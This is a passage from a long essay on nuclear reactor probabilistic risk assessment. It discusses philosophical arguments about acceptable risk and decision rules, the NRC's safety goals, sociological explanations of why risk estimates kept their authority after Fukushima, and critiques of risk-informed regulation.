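After the Executive Summary compared reactor risks with those of meteorites and cars, Rasmussen accused the public of inconsistency for accepting the larger risk of driving while opposing nuclear power. Shrader-Frechette answers with a game of Russian roulette in which the chance of a bullet is 1 in 17,000, the draft study's estimate for a core melt in a reactor-year. A sensible person could still refuse to play, because the game offers nothing worth the risk. The analogy shows why a probability alone cannot make a risk acceptable, though it exaggerates the danger, since the bullet kills and most core melts in the study would kill nobody outside the plant.

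Surveys suggest that many people's fear of nuclear power reflected more than a mistaken estimate of the death toll. Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of yearly deaths and the highest rating for risk. Their risk ratings could be predicted almost completely from how bad they thought an accident might be.

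In Harry Otway's surveys, supporters and opponents of nuclear power differed over its benefits: whether society needed it, whether it was economical, and whether it improved the quality of life. Their beliefs and feelings about its risks did not differ significantly. Both groups thought big government or big business controlled it, which supporters liked and opponents disliked. In 1982 Otway and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst, argued that people judge a technology as a whole, including its political and social effects. A lower core damage frequency would not satisfy someone who objects to control by big government or big business.

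Fischhoff and four colleagues argued in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk* that people accept options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks, and that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. Someone might accept a reactor if the only alternative were a dirty coal plant, but reject the same reactor once a cheap, safe substitute became available. They examined three ways of setting a standard and thought none was adequate alone: trusting professionals, using the risks society already tolerates as a benchmark, and formal analysis such as weighing costs against benefits. Using existing risks as a benchmark, for example, assumes that people chose them freely and with good information.

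### The average or the worst case?

Shrader-Frechette's longest argument is about which rule to use when choosing between options. Under the expected-value rule, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Under the maximin rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi defended expected value, and the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic rules of a society.

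Harsanyi thought maximin absurd because it ignores probabilities. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull local job or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so maximin requires the dull job. Shrader-Frechette replies that people may gamble with their own lives but need consent to gamble with other people's. She also points out that the crash has a known, low probability. She wants maximin only where a society imposes a danger on its members and nobody knows the probabilities.

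Harsanyi would treat unknown outcomes as equally likely. Shrader-Frechette tests this with a hypothetical choice about whether to keep reactors open, in which higher scores are better.

| | Operators careless | Operators careful | Average if equally likely | Average if careless is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reactors | −200 | 250 | 25 | −20 |
| Close reactors | 10 | 30 | 20 | 18 |

An analyst who assumes equal odds would keep the reactors open, which is the wrong choice if carelessness is 60 percent likely. But the expected-value rule favors closing them if the analyst uses the correct probability. The example is therefore a good argument against inventing probabilities, but a weaker one against expected value. Maximin would favor closing the reactors even if the chance of carelessness were one in a billion.

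Reactor risk also falls between the two cases. Analysts do not know the core damage frequency exactly, but thousands of reactor-years of operation rule out very high values for the reactor types in use. Maximin is easier to justify for new designs without an operating record, particularly if their safety depends on an estimate that nobody can test.

A more serious difficulty is that rejecting a reactor can also kill people. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor can generate in a year. At that rate, a coal plant with the same output as the reactor would kill roughly 90,000 to 1.8 million people over 10,000 years. A reactor that melted down once in that time and killed 45,000 people, the toll in the unpublished update of WASH-740, would kill fewer. Maximin might still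 favor coal if applied to each plant's worst single year. A supporter of maximin can answer that coal is not the only alternative, but then the choice depends on which alternatives are considered, as Fischhoff and colleagues argued.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Expected value also leaves out who gets the benefits and who faces the danger. Shrader-Frechette imagines a society of 1,000 people in which 100 do all the dangerous work and have a welfare score of 1, while the other 900 score 90. The average is 81.1. If everyone took turns at the work, all 1,000 would score 35. A rule that maximizes the average ranks the first society higher, however badly off its workers are.

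She takes her remedy from medical ethics. Doctors need a patient's informed consent even if the patient misunderstands the odds, and she thinks people who live near a hazardous plant have a similar right to consent. She argues that companies and governments should negotiate with them over safety measures and compensation.

Consent is harder to obtain for a reactor than for a medical operation. A patient can refuse treatment without preventing anyone else from having it, but a plant exposes a whole region, and some residents will probably refuse any offer. If each of them had a veto, almost nothing could be built. Shrader-Frechette answers that a society can give up avoidable risks and should share unavoidable ones fairly, but someone still has to decide which risks are avoidable.

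She also attacks the liability limit in the Price-Anderson Act. Congress raised it to $7.2 billion in 1988, less than 3 percent of the $283 billion to $358 billion that a Soviet economist estimated in 1990 as the cost of Chernobyl. She argues that if accidents are as unlikely as the industry says, full liability should cost it little. Raju later made a similar argument about foreign suppliers in India. But a company may fear bankruptcy from an event it thinks very unlikely, so the limit is weak evidence about the true probability. The argument is stronger as an objection about fairness, because people near the plant bear the losses that the company does not.

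### Which mistake is worse?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, even when they only test hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

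Suppose a new type of reactor has run for 500 reactor-years without a core melt. One regulator approves any reactor unless its record shows it to be dangerous, so this one passes. But a reactor type that averaged one melt per 1,000 reactor-years would still have a 61 percent chance of such a clean record. Another regulator requires 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, which would take about 3,000 reactor-years without a melt. The reactor fails this test even if its true rate is one per million reactor-years. The two regulators have the same evidence but disagree about whether to risk approving a dangerous reactor or rejecting a safe one.

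Shrader-Frechette calls the risk of rejecting a safe technology "industry risk" and the risk of approving a dangerous one "public risk". Scientists usually try to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist, and she thinks risk assessors have copied this habit by requiring strong evidence of danger. She would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to expose the public to public risk. She argues that protecting people from harm is more basic than giving them new benefits, and that the companies that profit most should bear most of the risk. The public also has less money and information to protect itself. In Michigan, a toxic chemical got into cattle feed in 1973, and officials denied farmers' reports for years while people ate contaminated meat.

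She allows exceptions where the benefits are large enough, but she still assumes that rejecting a safe technology mainly costs its makers money. If a coal plant replaces the rejected reactor, the decision harms the public too.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. PRA seems to fit this description. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Rasmussen's analysts made many such decisions before they had a total, for instance when they dropped accident sequences they thought too unlikely to matter.

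Even the choice of average can change the result. The NRC chose to compare mean estimates with its safety goals. If one expert in ten gives a far higher estimate than the rest, the mean can rise a hundredfold while the median stays the same. Jeffrey's defense works best when analysts publish the full range of estimates and the reasons for it, so that an official can apply a different standard.

Shrader-Frechette sometimes overstates how much risk numbers depend on value judgments. She says the 1 in 17,000 estimate of a core melt depends on value judgments about evacuation and weather. Those assumptions affect how many people an accident would harm, but not how often a core would melt. The speed of an evacuation is also a question of fact, even if analysts have to choose between a cautious estimate and an optimistic one.

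A current dispute in radiation protection involves the same choice. American nuclear plants and hospitals must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the second requirement and keep the limits, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. But the second requirement means reducing doses even below the limit when the cost is reasonable, which is a cautious way to handle doubt about the effects of small doses.

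### Can analysts leave the values to someone else?

In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, proposed that scientists assess a risk and that officials then manage it by weighing the assessment against costs, law and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two tasks separate so that an official who wanted a particular decision could not adjust the science to support it. The AEC's hopes for the Reactor Safety Study show why this separation matters.

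The committee acknowledged that scientists must choose between plausible assumptions when the evidence runs out, and that policy can influence the choice. It recommended written guidelines so that agencies would make these choices in advance and apply them consistently. It also opposed moving assessment into a separate organization, because assessors need to know what decision their work is for. These recommendations respond better to the charge that experts hide their values than to the charge that experts choose those values on their own.

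In 1996, another National Research Council committee addressed the second complaint by recommending an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which the people affected help to define the problem, choose which harms to study and interpret the results. Residents could, for example, ask for an estimate of lost farmland before the analysts began work. The sociologists Brian Wynne and Arie Rip also made who frames the question a central concern. Deliberation takes time, however, and does not guarantee agreement. A national regulator would still have to decide whose views count if a town near a plant disagreed with a distant city that uses its electricity.

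Cass Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was more skeptical of public judgment. His 2002 book *Risk and Reason* defended weighing costs against benefits and called for a large role for technical experts. He called the alternative "uninformed stabs in the dark", a phrase Shrader-Frechette (2003) quotes in her review of the book. He and Shrader-Frechette agree that governments should use numbers but disagree about how far experts should control what the numbers are used for.

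Practitioners can also fairly reply that an unstated judgment is harder to challenge than a stated one. Before the 1980s, American regulators licensed reactors after finding that they posed "no undue risk", without saying how much risk they were accepting. A critic could not ask whether that level was too high, because nobody had written it down. The NRC's advisers admitted in 1979 that risk estimates were uncertain and that many decisions would still rest on engineering judgment, but they wanted numerical goals as yardsticks for that judgment.

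### One-tenth of one percent

The NRC worked on its safety goals for six years. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment in 1982, and tried out a revised version from 1983. The early proposals show how much the limits depended on judgment. Chauncey Starr of EPRI suggested an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. The Atomic Industrial Forum's limit was ten times stricter. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor developer, offered a choice between policies that allowed 100 or 0.1 eventual cancer deaths from an accident that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years.

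The final policy of 1986 says that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any person's life or health. It also says that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives define this more precisely:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
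- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed turns these into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

The NRC presented 0.1 percent as low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern, not as a scientific finding. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. This is clearly a value judgment, and a critic can dispute it without changing the fault tree. Oddly, the comparison also means that if safer cars halved the rate of accidental death, the same goal would require reactors to be twice as safe.

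Both objectives concern the risk to an individual, so they do not depend on how many people live near the plant. The NRC's advisers pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985. It allows an average of one cancer death every five years if 100,000 people live within 10 miles, and ten times as many if a million do. The objective also treats one death every five years the same as an accident once in 10,000 years that kills 2,000 of the 100,000. It omits the extra weight for large accidents that the advisers had proposed in 1980.

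The NRC also tried to limit large accidents by suggesting, in its 1986 policy, that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". When the staff tried to define it, they found that under any definition the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they gave up in 1993. The NRC now uses benchmarks for core damage and for large early releases. Many plants that could cause a disaster would fail these benchmarks, but the NRC chose them mainly as substitutes for the health objectives.

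The most important omission is land contamination. The accident at Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed nobody promptly, so its harm would count as zero under the objective for prompt deaths. According to the NRC's history, the agency had considered the problem several times. In 1997 its staff cited Chernobyl as proof that contaminated land could be a major harm to society. In 2000 they recommended against a numerical goal because the methods for predicting contamination were too weak. They instead proposed a general statement about protecting the environment, which the commissioners did not adopt.

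After Fukushima, most of the NRC's advisers wanted it to explore whether its rules should give more weight to economic harm. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the guidance for weighing costs and benefits, which already included property damage. They said economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as protecting health and safety. This priority is defensible, but as a result the safety goals, unchanged since 1986, do not address whether people could go home after an accident.

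New reactors may follow different goals. Under Part 53, a licensing rule the NRC issued in 2026, companies propose their own risk measures and the levels they intend to meet, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the NRC must find the measures acceptable. Companies can choose measures that suit an unusual design, but critics may have to look for the value judgments in each application instead of in one public policy.

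## Why did the numbers keep their authority?

In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, the company that ran the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant sued the state of Vermont. The plant's reactor was similar in design to the ones that had melted down, and the state wanted to close it on safety grounds when its license expired the next year. But the NRC had just renewed the license for 20 years, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not overrule the NRC on reactor safety, so Vermont had to accept the NRC's conclusion even if it disagreed. Downer and Ramana begin their paper with this case to show how much authority the NRC's safety judgments carry.

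Officials kept trusting the estimates behind such judgments even after the NRC had disowned the first study's summary and three accidents had melted reactor cores. The law does not explain why, and sociologists and historians have looked for the reasons in politics and institutions.

### From consequences to probabilities

In Downer's summary, the sociologist Arie Rip argued in 1986 that American regulators shifted their attention from how much harm an accident could do to how likely one was. According to Rip, they did so because studies of the potential harm, such as WASH-740, threatened political support for nuclear power. Officials separated "credible" accidents, which deserved political attention, from "hypothetical" ones, which did not. Probabilistic assessment gave them an apparently objective way to call an accident hypothetical. A former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels expressed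 the idea in 1977: "once an accident becomes inconceivable, as far as I am concerned it is impossible".

Wellock's research in the AEC's archives supports much of this. In 1972 Hanauer wrote that calculating consequences without probabilities would produce "another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified". Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, calls the Reactor Safety Study an intense form of "content marketing".

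But the archives also show a technical reason for the change. Engineers had relied on the containment to hold in the radioactivity from even the worst accident. In 1966, reviewers of two large new reactors realized that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that from then on experts had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe. Regulators would therefore have needed probabilities after 1966 even if nobody had opposed nuclear power. However, Weinberg's account also suggests that the experts had settled on their conclusion before they had the numbers.

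Some people wanted probabilities because they were worried about safety. In 1950 the AEC's advisers, alarmed by a newly recognized danger at its reactors in Hanford, Washington, said proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would ease their concern. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed limiting the probability of a radioactive iodine release according to its size. He made the limit stricter for the largest releases because he thought the public feared one big accident more than many small ones.

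Rip explains well why the AEC wanted the study, but the order of events also counts against his account of what the study did. Officials were calling the worst accidents hypothetical before Rasmussen's team began work. The AEC had judged the probability of such accidents to be about one in 100 million and left them out of its environmental reviews. The Atomic Industrial Forum opposed research on extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Rasmussen's team then estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, which made a meltdown more credible than the industry had allowed. The team also calculated deaths, cancers and contaminated land, so it still studied consequences while adding probabilities.

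American politics may also explain less about other countries. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri, 2022) examines how France came to consider nuclear power safe despite its potential for destruction. Knowledge and safety standards spread between countries, and American practice was especially important to the French. A French regulator could therefore adopt an American way of thinking about accidents without sharing the AEC's reasons for it.

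### Numbers for officials under suspicion

The historian Theodore Porter gave a more general explanation in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. Critics of public officials usually accuse them of being arbitrary or biased, but an official who follows a calculation can answer that the result did not depend on anyone's preferences. He wrote, "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." This implies that officials will rely more on numbers when they have less public trust.

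The AEC's situation in early 1972 fits this well. It had recently lost the court case over its environmental reviews. In January it opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, and opponents accused it of silencing a dissenting staff member. Even members of the congressional committee that oversaw the agency spoke of breaking it up. In March the AEC turned to Rasmussen, partly because it wanted an outsider to lead the study.

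The NRC tried to measure the quality of plant management but dropped the attempt after companies resisted. This also fits Porter's theory, but it shows that a number protects an official only if the people it affects accept the method behind it. Reactor companies could accept fault trees more easily because the trees described equipment in terms that engineers already used.

*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022), a reply to Downer, describes something similar. Collins defends the nuclear industry and says he spent a full working life in it in Britain. He rejects the common division of safety arguments into numerical ones and matters of judgment, because engineers use judgment when they choose the assumptions for a calculation. Senior people who should check those judgments may never see them, so Collins thinks numerical assessments can shift responsibility to junior staff.

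Brian Wynne studied how official procedures can hide a disagreement. His 1982 book *Rationality and Ritual* examines a judge's 1977 public inquiry into a proposed plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel at Windscale, in northwest England. Wynne argued that the inquiry worked partly as a ritual that made the decision look like the product of impartial reason. Many objectors distrusted the institutions in charge or opposed the kind of future those institutions were planning, but the inquiry treated the dispute as a set of factual questions, so these objectors could appear simply to have the facts wrong.

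Wynne used the phrase "myth of expert objectivity" for the idea that experts stand outside disputes about technology. People can reasonably judge a technology by different standards, and a calculation that uses one of them does not show that the others are irrational. In *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, Wynne also distinguishes ordinary technical uncertainty from disagreement about what the risky system is. For example, one analyst might define a reactor as its pumps, valves and operators, while another also includes the contractors who repair the pumps and the agency that inspects them. Better data on pump failures would not settle which definition to use.

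This is a strong argument against using a core damage frequency to decide whether a country should build reactors, but it does not show that the frequency is wrong. Downer notes that most critics in this tradition write more about what calculations keep out of public debate than about the limits of the calculations themselves.

### How experts disowned Fukushima

In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer asks why the accident did not discredit nuclear risk assessment. He accepts that experts should not drop a theory at the first contrary result. An amateur who finds that water boils at 98 degrees Celsius, for example, probably has a faulty thermometer. But he thinks experts and journalists explained Fukushima in ways that would protect the assessments from almost any accident, and he sorts these explanations into four defenses.

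Downer uses the term "interpretive defense" for the claim that the assessment did not fail. The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima could be considered a "success", given the scale of the natural disaster, which its designers had not planned for. Engineers call such an event "beyond design basis", meaning worse than the conditions the plant was built to withstand. Downer answers that choosing those conditions is part of assessing a plant. If the sea can rise higher than the assessors assumed, they made a mistake, even if every later calculation was correct.

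People who use the relevance defense admit a failure but argue that it applies only to one place or one type of plant. Commentators described Fukushima's reactors as old and badly protected, and a report to Japan's parliament traced the accident's fundamental causes to Japanese culture. Downer points out that General Electric designed the reactors in the United States, where 23 of the same type were still in use, and that regulators had repeatedly reviewed the design and found it safe. The defense also has a poor record. Three years before Chernobyl, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety division wrote that a meltdown like Three Mile Island's was "practically impossible" in Chernobyl's type of reactor. After Chernobyl, Western officials called the disaster a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

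*In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) describes an August 2011 earthquake that shook the North Anna plant in Virginia harder than its designers had planned for. The plant did not melt down, but the event showed that designers outside Japan had also underestimated earthquakes.

Other accounts blamed people for breaking the rules, an argument Downer calls the compliance defense. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded that the accident had not revealed an unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer replies that people in every large organization break rules, so an assessment that assumes otherwise is wrong in the same way as one that underestimates earthquakes. Rules also need interpretation, and Wynne had argued that the operators at Three Mile Island responded reasonably to ambiguous instructions and information. Downer compares accidents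 to crimes, since no government can prevent all crime even though someone could have prevented any particular one.

Finally, experts can admit a mistake and say they have corrected it, which Downer calls the redemption defense. After Fukushima, the NRC found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators and began to revise them. Downer agrees that such revisions improve assessments but says nobody can know by how much, because the next accident may have a cause nobody has considered. He also doubts that the reviews changed much. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima, and its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licenses for that reason.

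Downer's objections work well against anyone who uses these defenses to claim that assessments are now reliable, but classifying an argument as one of these defenses does not refute it. Apostolakis's argument that old accidents are poor evidence about present reactors combines the relevance and redemption defenses, and he supported it with specific changes to American plants. Such an argument deserves more weight if later evidence could count against it. Minogue's claim that repairs had made accidents less likely after 1979 met this standard, because the near misses of the next two years could have contradicted it. Assurances that an accident "will not happen here" usually can't be checked in this way.

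Collins objects that engineers treat every disaster this way. The failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed an estimated 230,000 people. Its designers had planned for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, but the flood that came was one expected once in 2,000. The Chinese rebuilt the dam, and nobody accuses engineers of disowning the failure. Collins thinks that improvement after failure is normal engineering, and that Downer should explain why people judge nuclear accidents so much more harshly.

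The comparison with dams shows that repairing a design after an accident is not a sign of denial. But dams fail often enough that people can learn the failure rate without trusting a model. Collins counts 1,645 dam failures in the United States since 1848, or about ten a year. People cannot yet use experience to check a reactor maker's claim of one core melt in millions of years.

It is also unclear how much people still trusted the numbers after Fukushima. Downer's evidence includes the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction, which rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later. But Germany shut 8 of its 17 plants within months, and opposition grew in Japan. Governments that went ahead may have just wanted the electricity, so their decisions to build are weak evidence that anyone believed the estimates of core damage frequency.

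PRA also gained authority from the Three Mile Island accident, which rescued the Reactor Safety Study from irrelevance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the study. Wellock explains that the study regained credibility because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident. That success did not make its estimate of the overall accident frequency more reliable, but someone who hears that the study was right about Three Mile Island could easily assume that it did.

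### Private doubts and public statements

Downer and Ramana argue that nuclear experts admit the limits of PRA among themselves but hide them from everyone else. Their main evidence is the NRC's 2004 *Guidelines for External Risk Communication*, which advised staff not to say "I cannot guarantee" or "There are no guarantees in life". According to the guidelines, such statements add to public outrage by making people feel helpless. The guidelines also counted it as success when the media published the NRC's talking points and people used them to make decisions.

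The advice is partly about tone, and the passages Downer and Ramana quote do not tell anyone to conceal an error band. But staff who must avoid saying they cannot guarantee safety will find it hard to explain what a probability means. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the NRC's own 1979 instructions about disclosing uncertainty.

Downer found a similar tension in the summary of a 2010 meeting between NASA and the NRC. The summary emphasized that all models are wrong but some are useful, and warned on the same page that overly detailed models might reduce decision-makers' confidence.

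The clearest evidence that anyone meant to reassure the public comes from governments. Soon after Fukushima, a British civil servant wrote in an internal email that officials needed to show the events were "all part of the safety processes" of a 1960s reactor. Downer adds that other leaked emails showed the British government working with nuclear companies to play down the accident. In 2012 Japan's trade minister, Yukio Edano, testified that the country's nuclear regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because it feared that adopting them would undermine public trust. Protecting confidence in reactors may therefore have left people in Japan less prepared for an accident.

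In 1996, Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow had described a related problem in the plans to evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. They found the assumptions so unrealistic that they considered the plans a performance for the public. At Fukushima, the emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater, and workers had to borrow flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges. The NRC had written guidelines for severe accidents at American plants but did not require operators to show that they knew them.

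Collins calls the charge of insincerity false. He took part in yearly emergency exercises for about 16 years, and he counts at least 35 nuclear exercises a year in mainland Britain. But he concedes that the plans were not good enough, since reviews after Fukushima led British plants to add mobile pumps and generators. A bad plan does not by itself show that the planners were insincere, because people can sincerely prepare for the wrong accident.

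Regulators also published much criticism of their own estimates. The NRC paid for both the Lewis Committee's report and the precursor study. John Ma put his objections to the AP1000 on record through the agency's procedure for internal dissent, and Downer and Ramana found them there. They also cite Apostolakis as an expert unusually open about the limits of PRA, and one of the articles they cite appeared in *Science*.

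These doubts were public, but a person had to know where to look. They appeared in technical documents but were mostly missing from the short statements that politicians and reporters used. UCS had complained about this in 1974.

Collins agrees that the industry has given a false impression that it can calculate extremely small probabilities, but he also blames the public. He argues that people have an exaggerated fear of radiation and accept only absolute assurances, so the industry provides them. He says that a designer who hesitated when a reporter asked whether a new bridge was safe would destroy confidence in it. Collins offers no evidence that people would reject an honest account of uncertainty. The NRC gave such an account in January 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later, so nobody can tell how the public would otherwise have responded.

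Some of the criticism was careless too. Downer writes that experts claim to know a plant's reliability to seven decimal places. Collins calls this preposterous, because one in 10 million is an estimate of how rare an event is, not of how precisely anyone knows its probability. Downer also treats the Rasmussen Report and WASH-1400 as two studies, when they are the same one. These mistakes do not affect his main argument, but they make his history less reliable than Wellock's.

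### Does it matter why people believe a number?

A social explanation of a belief does not show that the belief is false. Sociologists of science have a rule, called symmetry, that scholars should look for the same kinds of causes behind true and false beliefs. The AEC's political troubles would help explain why it promoted an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years even if the estimate were right.

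The reason the numbers kept their authority can still affect how much an outsider should trust them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of proposed reactor designs are safe, and that a regulator approves 99 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. The chance that an approved design is safe is then 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.20), or 83 percent. If political pressure leads the regulator to approve 90 percent of the unsafe designs, the chance falls to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or 52 percent. Approval then barely raises the chance above the original 50 percent, even though no individual design has become more dangerous.

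A result that an institution did not want, such as the high core melt probability in Rasmussen's draft, deserves more trust. A manufacturer needs a low number to sell its reactor, so its claim of one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years deserves less trust. Critics' estimates call for the same caution if those critics would have opposed the plant whatever the evidence.

Sociologists who followed the principle of symmetry traditionally didn't say which side of a technical dispute was right. Downer and Ramana defend taking sides on reactors because reactor assessments require near-certainty about events too rare to check. They argue that climate scientists may also play down their disagreements in public, but that their predictions are still plausible conclusions from evidence. They compare a climate scientist to a doctor who promises that a broken arm will heal, and a nuclear regulator to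 one who promises that the patient will never break an arm again.

Their defense depends on the argument about extreme reliability, not on the history of why officials wanted the numbers. It is therefore strongest against claims of one accident in millions of years and weaker against the estimate of one in 20,000, which operating experience can now roughly test. Collins rejects most of what Downer says about the industry but sets a similar limit. He guesses that analysts can calculate accident probabilities down to about one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but he thinks they cannot calculate one in a million because nobody can list every way a plant might fail. He also accepts Downer's view that assessments are judgments open to dispute, provided nobody takes this to mean they are unfounded.

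## Does using the numbers to relax rules make reactors less safe?

In 1979 the NRC told its staff not to base decisions mainly on the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA throughout its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed. After that, critics argued less about whether the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right and more about whether a plant owner could use such estimates to justify testing a pump less often.

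The NRC's 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, traces regulators' wider use of probabilities to the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators had previously used them only for special questions, such as whether an aircraft might hit a plant. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using them more widely.

Most American reactor rules are deterministic, meaning they specify the accidents a plant must withstand and require fixed margins and backups. Risk-informed regulation keeps these rules but uses PRA as one input to deciding how strictly to apply them. An owner might get permission to test a valve less often if the valve hardly affects the core damage frequency, while NRC inspectors pay more attention to valves that affect it more.

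The NRC's policy aimed first to improve safety decisions, and also to use the agency's staff more efficiently and reduce unnecessary burden on plant owners. Of the 17 organizations and individuals who commented on the draft, 12 explicitly supported wider use of PRA. One commenter worried that the policy favored deregulation, and another worried that it would add a new layer of rules.

The worry about deregulation had some basis. To impose a new requirement on existing plants, the NRC generally has to show that it would substantially increase safety and be worth the cost. An owner who wants to drop a requirement only has to show that the risk would rise very little. The NRC could therefore reject many small improvements while approving many small relaxations.

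### How small is a small increase?

NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, lists the conditions for relaxing a requirement. A change must comply with current rules unless the owner requests an exemption. It must also preserve several layers of protection and leave enough safety margin. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the results.

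| Calculated rise in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

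Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standby pump develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 months and that workers find the fault at the next test. With monthly tests, a fault lasts half a month on average, so the pump is out of action 0.0005 of the time. With quarterly tests, the figure is 0.0015. If the plant needs the pump once in 100 reactor-years, and the only other protection fails 1 time in 100, the rise in core damage frequency is

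0.01 × 0.01 × (0.0015 − 0.0005) = 0.0000001

This is one in 10 million reactor-years, a tenth of the lowest limit in the table.

Practitioners argue that such a comparison is sounder than an estimate of total risk. If the analyst has overlooked a kind of earthquake that would destroy the plant whether or not the pump worked, the omission doesn't affect the difference, because the earthquake adds the same risk before and after the change. The guide similarly states that fewer disputes about models matter when a change affects only part of the plant.

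But subtraction does not remove errors in the numbers that multiply the change. If a design flaw makes the other protection fail 1 time in 5, the increase is 20 times larger, or 2 in a million, and the request moves into the middle row of the table. The comparison is reliable only if the analyst understands everything that has to fail along with the pump.

Small increases in risk can also add up, so the NRC tells owners in its guide to track the cumulative effect. The NRC said it could in theory have allowed larger increases and still adequately protected the public. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties, and because safety problems were still emerging in a mature industry. It also expected owners to look for requirements that they should tighten.

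### Assumptions and operating records

In his 2000 UCS report, *Failing the Grade*, David Lochbaum argued that plant assessments were not good enough to support decisions to relax rules. Most of the assessments came from a program that began in 1988, when the NRC told owners to look for their plants' weaknesses. The NRC had said in 1995 that the program's results did not provide a complete basis for regulatory decisions. Lochbaum compared the assumptions in the assessments with plants' operating records.

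The assessments assumed that plants met every safety requirement. Owners reported 1,473 violations in 1997, although this was about half the number in 1987. The count is a poor measure of risk, since a violation may be minor. The nine reactors that stayed shut for all of 1997 are more significant, because their owners were repairing safety equipment that the assessments had treated as sound.

Owners had also reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994, nearly one a day. At a meeting in January 1999, NRC chairman Shirley Jackson asked how assessments dealt with such errors. Ashok Thadani, the agency's research director, said they did not. He called a design failure "a blunder" rather than a random event, because a plant either has the flaw or does not.

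Thadani's reasoning is weak, because an analyst can assign a probability to a possible flaw, as Ord and colleagues did for mistakes in an argument. Suppose random faults disable a backup system 1 time in 10,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that an undiscovered flaw would stop it from working in a real accident. The system's chance of failing is then about 1 in 100, almost all of it due to the possible flaw.

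Most assessments also ignored aging by using constant failure rates, although equipment usually fails more often when new and when worn out. In 1986 an eroded pipe burst at the Surry plant and scalded four workers to death. Analysts can raise a failure rate once worn parts begin to fail, but the evidence may come too late for rare failures.

Lochbaum also objected that assessments treated the reactor vessel as unbreakable. A large break would drain water faster than all the emergency pumps could replace it, so no other system could protect the core. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle. The assessments left out used fuel, although researchers at Brookhaven had estimated that an accident in a storage pool could kill tens of thousands of people.

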